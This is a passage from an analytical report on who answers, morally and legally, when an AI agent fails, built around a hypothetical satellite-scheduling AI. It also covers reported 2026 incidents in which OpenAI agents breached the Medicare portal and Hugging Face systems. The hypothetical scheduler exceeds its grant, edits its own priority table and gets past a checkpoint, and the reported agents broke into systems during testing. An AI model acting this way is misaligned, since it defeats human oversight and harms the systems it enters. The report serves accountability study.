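4. The machine cannot deserve blame either, because it cannot understand a reproach or suffer a punishment.
5. So nobody deserves blame.

Sparrow considered who could be held responsible when a robot commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the robot would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander gave an order that did not determine what the robot would do, and holding her responsible seems less fair the more autonomous the robot is. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that states should not use such weapons. Matthias wrote that societies can either give up these machines or accept the gap in responsibility.

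Critics mostly accept that blame requires control and foresight, but deny that makers and users always lack them. The partners can predict that the scheduler might exceed its grant, especially after the incidents of 2026, even if they can't predict which night. Someone who leaves an untrained dog in a playground deserves blame for leaving it there, though she can't say which child it will bite. Similarly, an official can deserve blame for giving an unpredictable agent control of a satellite without a working checkpoint.

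This reply covers only careless officials. If the partners tested, limited and monitored the scheduler, and it still failed in a way no expert had imagined, probably nobody deserves blame. That result is tolerable, and people accept it when an unprecedented storm brings down a well-built bridge, as long as somebody finds out why it fell.

Another view is that a person can take on a duty to answer for a failure without being at fault. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that someone of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They compared this to signing a blank cheque. She would have to explain the outcome, put it right where she can, and perhaps lose her post. She would not be guilty of the machine's acts, and punishing her as if she were would make her a scapegoat. For the arrangement to be fair, she would need the power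 to inspect the system and switch it off.

Together, these replies imply that no one is to blame for the few failures that no careful person could have foreseen. Someone is still accountable for those failures, as long as the government has assigned a person to answer for them.

### The operator nearest the accident

In practice, one person may take too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the reputations of the system and its makers.

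One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They then reduced the emergency cooling. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the operators had acted on a badly designed display.

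The duty officer who approves a diversion at 3 a.m. is in a similar position. The log will show her name beside the command, but not that the scheduler's summary left out the ally's convoy or that she had 90 seconds to decide. Requiring a second officer's approval may only add another name to the log. The partners can protect both officers by saving exactly what each saw on her screen and how long she had to decide. An inquiry could then judge each officer on the information she had at the time.

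Some operators deserve the blame they receive, while others are crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. An officer who lends her login to a colleague has a choice, and the involvement of a computer should not excuse her. The fair test is whether the operator understood the action, could have refused it, and had time to do so.

### Control without approving every action

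By 2018, campaigners and diplomats had used the phrase "meaningful human control" about autonomous weapons for years without agreeing on a definition. That year, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for it, neither of which requires a person to approve each action.

Under the tracking condition, a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The scheduler failed this condition in the patrol boat's case because it responded to the type of agency making the request rather than the danger to life. Although it followed the priority table exactly, it was outside the control of its designers and users in this sense.

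The tracing condition requires that investigators can trace an outcome to at least one person who both understood what the system could do and knew that others could rightly hold her responsible for its effects. In a large organisation, these two kinds of knowledge can easily end up with different people. The engineer understands the priority table but considers it routine configuration, while the minister knows she will have to answer for the constellation but has never heard of the table. Neither satisfies the condition, and adding more people like them would not help.

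The tracking and tracing conditions are more useful for designing a system than for judging a person after a failure. Both are matters of degree, and there is no agreed threshold for how well a system must track human reasons. But an organisation can check the tracing condition before a system runs by asking one named official to describe the system's limits and confirm that she is accountable for it.

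### Whether command responsibility can cover an AI

International criminal law already holds superiors responsible for some crimes that they neither committed nor ordered. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is guilty if her forces commit a war crime and three things are true:

- She had effective control over them, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crime. Rank alone is not enough.
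- She knew about the crime or should have known. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses this standard for military commanders and a stricter one for civilian superiors.
- She did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, stop it, or report it for prosecution.

The standard does not make commanders guilty of every crime their troops commit. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly weighed the difficulties Bemba faced in investigating troops in another country.

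Parts of the doctrine would apply well to an AI agent. A commander who can switch the scheduler off has more effective control over it than most commanders have over a distant platoon. She can also get better warning from its logs than from village rumours. In a 2019 paper on autonomous weapons, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that commanders can control whether these weapons do harm, and that a superior can be morally responsible because they are in command.

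Command responsibility does not legally fit AI agents, however, because it depends on a subordinate's crime. An agent is not a legal person and has no guilty intent, so it cannot commit a war crime for its commander to answer for. The commander also cannot punish an agent, since retraining or deleting it is closer to repairing a faulty radar than to holding a court martial. Most wrongful diversions would not be war crimes anyway. The doctrine still applies as usual when a human subordinate uses an agent to commit a crime.

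The partners could borrow the doctrine's structure for their own disciplinary rules. A commander would answer for an agent's action if she had the power to stop it, knew or should have known that it was likely, and did nothing. Suppose the scheduler tries to make a second diversion 30 times in one week, and the checkpoint refuses each attempt and reports it to her. If she ignores the reports and the scheduler gets around the checkpoint on the eighth day, she can hardly claim that she didn't expect it. But if she receives 500 alerts a day, "should have known" would make her another crumple zone, so the rule is fair only if the alerts are few enough to read.

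### Who signs, who uses and who buys

Governments already divide responsibility for a computer system among several offices. In US federal agencies, an authorising official accepts a system's risks before it runs. A deputy may prepare the decision, but NIST's rules require the official to make and sign it personally, so investigators can identify who accepted the risks and when. The official focuses mainly on security and privacy, though, and a scheduler that correctly follows a bad priority table may pass every security test. Someone also has to accept the risk that the system will work as built and still serve the wrong user.

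An official who can accept risk can often waive rules too. The Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult other officials and record the technical and operational reasons, and cannot waive laws or government-wide policy. This gives an inquiry a good record to examine, but the same person can both waive a limit and approve the use it would have prevented.

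The commander and the operator answer for how they use a system. US policy requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon system to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, the system's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

The buyer decides what the supplier must build, and has the most influence before signing a contract. If the buyer does not order a decision record, the commander will have none to read. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, partly to see how ready the agencies were to share what they had learned. Buyers who do not share such lessons are likely to omit the same clause from later contracts.

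A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 makes development teams fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes for them, so they cannot blame the coding assistant for a fault in the checkpoint. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

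The Pentagon can make individual officials responsible for approvals. In a memo on counter-drone equipment signed on 28 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every approval hurdle have a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo is meant to reduce delay, and it probably will. But an official who must justify refusals in writing, but not approvals, has a reason to approve. For the twelve satellites, requiring a short signed reason for both approvals and refusals would be better.

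### What Directive 3000.09 covers and leaves out

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human judgement and AI is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 version appears to be still in force.

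The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) would not help the three partners much, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. An imaging satellite is unarmed, and the software that schedules it is not a weapon. An AI could therefore leave a warship without satellite coverage in a battle, and the directive's requirement for human judgement over the use of force would not apply to that decision.

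A wider definition of a weapon would close part of this gap. CSIS argues that the department should treat the software-driven kill chain as itself a weapon system. That could bring targeting software such as Maven under the directive, and perhaps a satellite scheduler when it serves a strike. The wider definition would not cover a scheduler that diverts a satellite's camera from a naval patrol to a flood.

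Congress is considering similar language. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's draft defence act would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not specify what human judgement would look like. And because the draft's language on responsibility also concerns force, it would not cover the sharing of satellites and bandwidth.

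Trump's memorandum covers AI throughout the military and intelligence agencies, not only in weapons. It states that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable". In context, that sentence concerns obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and it does not mention an AI that gives one command's satellite to another. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but its public text does not assign that job to anyone. A classified annex or the separate policy it orders for AI in national security systems may do so.

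The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. On a natural reading, an AI agent cannot be part of that chain, so a person must answer at every level.

The Space Review argues that those responsible for how satellites are allocated in a crisis can already be identified. It lists the Pentagon's chief AI office, the Space Force command that writes Golden Dome's requirements, and the staff who write requirements for the combatant commands. Each has a part in the problem, but the list includes no individual who must answer when a satellite turns the wrong way.

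### Britain's senior officers for responsible AI

The British Ministry of Defence has a broader rule, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Published in November 2024, it applies to AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, from weapons to office software, so it would cover a satellite scheduler. It implements the ministry's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes.

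Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how that organisation applies the rules. An investigator who finds that nobody assessed a scheduler's risks can begin with that officer. The commander who uses the scheduler and the team that built it still have their own duties.

JSP 936 is better than a rule limited to weapons because it also covers the systems that determine which forces can see and communicate. But an officer who oversees every AI project in a large organisation is not closely involved in any single decision, and she may lack the staff to check the projects or the power to stop one. JSP 936 is also internal policy, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament.

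### A watchdog's look at ten Pentagon projects

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a rare review of whether the Pentagon's offices for responsible AI work as intended. It surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different one of more than 300 projects to build AI weapons or tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the projects include tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions.

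GAO compared the projects with six responsible-AI tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. Four officials said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their projects after deployment, as the tenets encourage. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department had signalled that people should follow the tenets but had not issued them as an instruction.

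In February 2026, only three of the ten authorised posts were filled in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, the office meant to help these officials. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The division's parent office said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its reorganisation. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

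Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. If GAO had picked them at random, finding problems in four would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12% to 74% of all the projects. That range is only an illustration because GAO did not pick them at random. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* calls them selected use cases, one from each of ten components. The officials also described their own projects, and they may have been reluctant to report failings to an auditor.

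The sample can still show that the problems exist. At least four projects had requirements that their own officials considered out of line with the tenets, and a survey of all 300 could not change that. Monitoring may well continue on the three projects with "don't know" answers, but an official who helped build one could not say so, which suggests that nobody had clearly assigned the task. The staffing figures don't depend on the sample, because they describe the whole division.

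An earlier GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills. In October, GAO asked Congress to order the department to act on GAO's earlier recommendations, including one to define which organisations do what in AI. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said that the Pentagon had plenty of principals but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

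The Pentagon's defence is that committees take time it does not have. Hegseth complained in January that staffing and committee cycles took months or years. That would be a fair criticism of a council that met for its own sake, but four components told GAO that during the council's break they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased. Leaving seven posts empty is also unlikely to speed up any project.

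### When the blame reached the top of the US Air Force

Blame for a failed control sometimes reaches senior officials. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber, believing the warheads were dummies. Several teams skipped checks that would have revealed the mistake. The bomber flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the weapons were missing from their guarded storage.

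The Air Force first disciplined people close to the event. It removed several commanders, including the colonel in charge of the bomber wing at Minot, and decertified dozens of airmen from handling nuclear weapons. Then in March 2008 the Pentagon discovered that it had mistakenly shipped nuclear missile parts to Taiwan in 2006 instead of helicopter batteries. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered an inquiry by Admiral Kirkland Donald, who found a pattern of declining standards and weak oversight behind both events. In June 2008 Gates obtained the resignations of the Air Force's civilian secretary, Michael Wynne, and its top general, Michael Moseley.

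Neither man had loaded a missile or known that the warheads were live. They answered for letting standards slip across the service, which was a failure of their own offices. Some observers thought their disputes with Gates over fighter aircraft also counted against them, so the case is not a pure example of accountability.

In this case, holding people above the wing accountable took a second failure, an investigator from outside the Air Force (Donald was a naval officer), and a superior willing to dismiss both leaders. The rules for handling nuclear weapons also named who had to check what, so investigators could identify which checks people had missed. An inquiry into an AI agent's diversion may have no such list, and could stop at the duty officer because hers is the only name in the log.

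### Naming the people for the twelve satellites

The three partners can write the list themselves before the scheduler starts work.

| Role | Who holds it | What she answers for | Power she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | One senior official whom all three partners appoint | Letting the scheduler run, its grant and the priority table | To suspend the scheduler |
| Commander | Each partner's head of operations | Her organisation's requests and the satellites it releases | To refuse a release |
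| Duty officer | The officer on shift | Her approvals and overrides, judged on what she could see | To refuse a diversion |
| Control engineer | The head of the team that runs the checkpoint | Its settings, tests and logs | To block an untested change |
| Buyer | The official who signs the supplier's contract | Terms on records, testing and notice of failures | To reject a system that lacks them |

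In the case where the scheduler raised the flood's rank in the priority table and the planning software moved two more cameras, the risk owner has to explain this to all three governments. She is accountable because she let the scheduler run while it could edit the table. The control engineer has to explain why the checkpoint did not protect the table. Most of the blame is the risk owner's if he had warned her in writing and she went ahead anyway, but much of it is his if he knew the table was unprotected and kept quiet. The duty officer is not accountable, even if she was the only person awake at the time, because she approved nothing.

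Suppose the checkpoint did protect the table, and the scheduler got past it through a flaw no specialist had seen. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the risk owner must still explain the gap, suspend the scheduler until the engineers repair the flaw, and tell the ministry what it missed in the strait.

The risk owner should be one person and not a committee, because each committee member could say that the others had wanted the scheduler. Some officials will object that one person cannot fairly answer for three governments, and that a committee would represent them better. To address this, the partners could let a committee advise her and allow any of the three governments to demand an explanation from her.

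Satellites also usually stay in service longer than a risk owner stays in the job. When the risk owner leaves, her successor should sign for the current grant and priority table, as in a handover of satellite control. If the post falls vacant, the scheduler's grant should lapse until somebody signs.

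## Legal liability of developers, contractors and states

The risk owner can explain the gap in monitoring and lose her post without anyone receiving compensation. Compensation depends on liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished. Someone harmed by an AI agent's diversion might take legal action against the company that developed the agent, the contractor that supplied it or the government that used it. Each has its own defences, and one party's defence can strengthen another's.

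### What a prosecutor would have to prove against a developer

Legislators wrote most computer-crime laws with human intruders in mind. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor must show that the defendant intentionally caused unauthorised access to restricted data and knew the access was unauthorised.

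Defence lawyers can argue that an agent's break-in falls outside both laws. Only a person or a company can commit the crime, so the prosecutor has to prove intent among the developer's staff. In the Medicare case, no one has shown that anyone at OpenAI chose the portal as a target or knew that the agent had got in. Mills (2026) writes in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecuting OpenAI would be difficult because prosecutors would need to prove human intent, and reports that no one had filed criminal charges by 13 October.

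A lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters that restrict harmful cyber actions and then supervised the agents poorly, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. These allegations give some support to the argument that the company was reckless, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk and took it without justification. But recklessness is not enough for the basic access offence in either country. American law punishes recklessly causing damage, but only if the person first broke in intentionally. The Australian code accepts recklessness about whether a change impairs data, but the defendant must still have known that the change was unauthorised.

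Intention or knowledge may be easier to prove against a company that carries on after a warning. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person intends a result if they are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The Code also lets a court attribute intention and knowledge to a company whose culture tolerated the offence. American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

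The timing weakens this reply in the Medicare case. The agent entered the portal in June, before the July attack on Hugging Face, so that attack could not have served as a warning. Earlier employee complaints about poor monitoring might have, if they covered this kind of risk. A prosecutor would have a better case over a similar intrusion after July. But a company running billions of tests may know that some agent will break in somewhere without knowing about any particular intrusion, and a court may find that general knowledge insufficient. A conviction over the Medicare portal seems unlikely on the published evidence.

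Australia has not tested the question in court. Deputy Prime Minister Marles said a taskforce would examine "what it means to have gained an unauthorised access, albeit in an unintended way", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). The government also planned to consider referring the matter to police, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, an odd reason given that the prime minister had announced the intrusion himself. Head Topics, which reported the police's answer, states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on that. Asked on 10 November whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges, Albanese did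 not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The Australian government's rapid review proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone at the company intended. The offence seems fair for companies that ignore known dangers, but it would be hard to apply until regulators or courts settle which precautions are reasonable. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the 1986 Act to "AI agent operators", as Mills notes.

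### Civil claims and regulators' actions over the 2026 incidents

A civil claimant need only prove her case on the balance of probabilities, and some claims do not require intent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, brought the first suit over the Hugging Face attack in a complaint dated 29 September. LASST says OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused someone or something else to, in breach of California's computer-crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January. The section stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

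Section 1714.46 removes one defense, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI may still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Because Hugging Face has not joined the suit, LASST must also show a loss of its own. LASST says it spent staff time and money responding to the incident, which gives it grounds to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Private claimants under that law can obtain court orders and the return of money they lost to the defendant, but not damages. LASST could therefore win and change OpenAI's conduct without obtaining compensation for anyone the agents harmed.

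California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a larger civil case on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If Bonta can prove this, it would counter the argument that nobody can foresee what an autonomous agent will do. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that relays NBC News. No court has ruled on these allegations.

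The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. At that point it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

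The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. To prove deception, it must show a misleading claim that would matter to consumers. Neither requires proof that anyone intended a break-in. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, in The Indian Express, reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has compared AI to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. The comparison fits cases where a user orders an attack better than cases where a developer's agent attacks without an order. The law would also fit poorly if the victim were a defence ministry whose satellite was diverted, because a ministry is not an ordinary consumer.

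Fifteen other states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman in June over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, as SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported. After the breaches, the state asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. In October, eight state attorneys general filed a consumer-protection suit, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions without detailing the claims.

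None of these actions would repay Services Australia for its investigation, and the agency would have to calculate the cost before it could claim it from OpenAI. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* notes that Australian claimants can use subpoenas and discovery, the procedure that makes each side disclose relevant documents, so an agency that sued could obtain the company's records. The law firm also raises a possible claim for serious invasion of privacy, but a claim over the Medicare portal would probably fail because no one has found evidence that the agent saw anybody's personal records.

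### The American government contractor defence

A company that supplies the military has a further defence. In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned, and his father argued that Boyle could not escape because the hatch opened outwards against the water. A jury awarded the father $725,000 from the manufacturer's parent company. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions are met:

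- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that a jury should not second-guess a design the government had deliberately chosen, and that suppliers would pass the cost of such verdicts on to the government through higher prices.

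The defence fits some AI failures much better than others. If the three partners wrote and approved the priority table, the supplier that built it into the scheduler has a good defence when the table sends a camera to an empty valley. But if the specification limited the scheduler to one diversion at a time and it made three, the system did not conform, and the supplier is exposed to liability. A developer that sells the military a general-purpose language model would struggle to meet the first condition, because it chose the training itself and no official approved a precise specification of how the model would behave.

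The duty to warn gives a supplier a reason to tell the government that its agents sometimes evade limits, which the government needs to know. But once the government has accepted the risk, the supplier is better protected, and a victim may have to sue the government instead.

### When the government cannot be sued either

The US government can be sued only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many claims for negligence by federal employees. An AI agent is not an employee, so a claimant has to identify an employee who was negligent, such as an official who left a priority table unprotected.

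The Act's discretionary-function exception protects officials' policy choices, even bad ones. A court asks whether the official had a choice, and then whether it was the sort of choice that involves weighing social, economic or political aims. Ranking floods above naval patrols almost certainly qualifies. But if a regulation required every diversion to pass a checkpoint and an official skipped it, the exception would not apply, because she had no choice. This gives governments an unfortunate incentive to issue flexible guidance instead of firm rules, because agencies that do so keep more of their immunity.

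Another exception bars claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It held that the exception applied even though Congress had not declared war, and that neither the government nor the companies owed the victims a duty of care in combat.

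The two kinds of protection can therefore leave a victim with no one to sue. The contractor is protected because it followed the government's specification or worked in combat, and the government is protected because its choice was discretionary or its forces were fighting. The families of the Flight 655 victims did eventually receive money through a settlement between the United States and Iran. In 1996, after nearly eight years and a case between the two governments, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

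The defences have a reasonable purpose. A commander who feared a lawsuit over every decision might hesitate when delay would cost lives, and courts are badly placed to judge a battle. These reasons are much weaker for a supplier that broke the military's instructions, because a court could hold it liable without second-guessing any military choice.

### Whether an AI's acts are the state's acts

A government can also bring a claim against another government under international law. It must show that the conduct is attributable to the other state and breached an obligation owed to the claimant. The main rules on attribution are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts widely apply the articles, although they are not a treaty.

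Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ, such as a ministry or an army, counts as the state's act even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided it acts in an official capacity. A state therefore cannot escape responsibility for a soldier's conduct on duty by showing that he disobeyed orders. The question for AI is whether the same rule applies when a scheduling system acts outside the permissions it was given.

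Legal scholars disagree about how to attribute the actions of military AI to a state. Bérénice Boutin's 2023 article on military AI and state responsibility treats AI as something that people in state organs use, so the legal question is about those people's conduct. Magdalena Pacholska argued the same year that AI raises no unique problem, because a commander authorises its use. But she suggested that if states ever field weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation, it might be fairer to treat these systems like state organs. Article 7 would then directly cover actions that exceed their authority.

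Whether the scheduler counts as a tool or as something like a state organ matters most when nobody was careless. If it is a tool, the state's conduct consists of deploying and supervising it, and the state can say that its officers did both properly. If it resembles an organ, its unauthorised diversion is itself the state's act. The tool view seems closer to current law, because a state's internal law normally determines what its organs are, and no well-known legal system gives software that status. On either view, if an outsider took control of the scheduler, their commands would not normally be the state's acts, though the state might be responsible for failing to protect the system.

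This disagreement may matter less than the terms of the states' agreement. If the partners' treaty guarantees the ministry three satellites over the strait, a government that fails to provide them has broken its promise whether its scheduler is a tool or an organ, unless the treaty requires only reasonable efforts. Without such a promise, the claim fails under either classification. Rebecca Crootof similarly argued in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon can do terrible harm without anyone committing a war crime, and that states should have to pay for such harm anyway.

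### What the space treaties cover

Space law makes it easier to hold a state responsible for what private companies do. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, including those of companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. A government could not dismiss a diversion as a private matter just because a contractor ran the satellite constellation.

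Article VII makes launching states liable for damage their space objects cause to other states or their people. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for or arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility. The 1972 Liability Convention sets the standard of proof:

- For damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, the launching state is strictly liable, so the claimant does not need to prove carelessness.
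- For damage to another state's space object anywhere else, the claimant must prove fault.

States have hardly used the Convention. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without accepting liability.

The Convention defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. A ministry that loses an afternoon's satellite images has suffered none of these. If the loss of images leads to a death, the death is damage, but the satellite must have caused it, and that is harder to determine. Lawyers have had much the same argument about navigation satellites, whose faulty signals could run a ship aground. Some would accept an indirect cause if the link were close enough. Others think the drafters meant only collisions, crashes and contamination,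 and the history of the Convention mostly supports this view.

### The lost ship

Suppose the scheduler's edit to the priority table turns two extra cameras from the strait to the river. While nobody is watching the strait, a small boat lays mines there. A cargo ship from a fourth country hits one and sinks, and 20 people die. Assume also that US law governs any claims in national courts.

The families' first difficulty is causation, because they have to show that the ship would probably have survived if the cameras had stayed on the strait. Suppose there was an 80% chance that a satellite would have passed while the boat was at work, a 70% chance that an analyst would then have recognised minelaying, and a 70% chance that a warning would then have reached the ship in time. The chance of all three is about 39%. Courts usually require more than 50% for the whole chain, so the families would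 lose even though each step was more likely than not. If each step had an 80% chance, the total would be about 51% and they would narrowly succeed.

| Route | What the claimant must show | Where the claim probably fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting the developer | Someone at the company intended unauthorised access | Nobody meant the scheduler to edit the table |
| Suing the developer for negligence | Careless design or testing caused the sinking | Causation, and the partners' own failure to protect the table |
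| Suing the contractor | A defect in the system it supplied | The government approved a design that let the scheduler edit the table |
| Suing the government | A careless employee, and no exception | Officials had discretion over the table and its protection |
| State responsibility | Breach of a duty owed to the ship's country | Nobody had promised that country a watch on the strait |
| Liability Convention | Damage caused by a space object | The satellites touched nothing, and a mine sank the ship |

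How closely a state watches its territory can affect its legal responsibility for what happens there. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody had proved who laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania must have known about them because it watched the channel so closely, and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships. In the invented case, the diversion helps the ministry, because a government whose cameras were pointing elsewhere can plausibly say that it knew nothing.

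The families would probably have the best chance of winning a claim against a supplier that knew its scheduler edited tables it was not supposed to change and did not tell the government. The supplier's failure to disclose this would defeat the contractor defence and help the families prove negligence. They would still have to prove causation, and a court might bar the claim if it decided that the watch was part of a war.

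### Three proposed remedies

Strict liability would make developers or operators pay for harm their AI causes even if they were careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat the training and use of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The European Union has taken a smaller step with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness. The directive covers death and injury but not property used only for business, so in Europe the families might have a claim where the shipowner had none.

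The main objection to strict liability is that it can make the wrong party pay. The scheduler's developer did not decide to leave the priority table unprotected, and making the developer pay would give the partners less reason to fix their own mistakes. Lawmakers could make the system's operator liable instead, but here the operator is a government, which would first have to waive its immunity. Strict liability also does not address the 39% problem.

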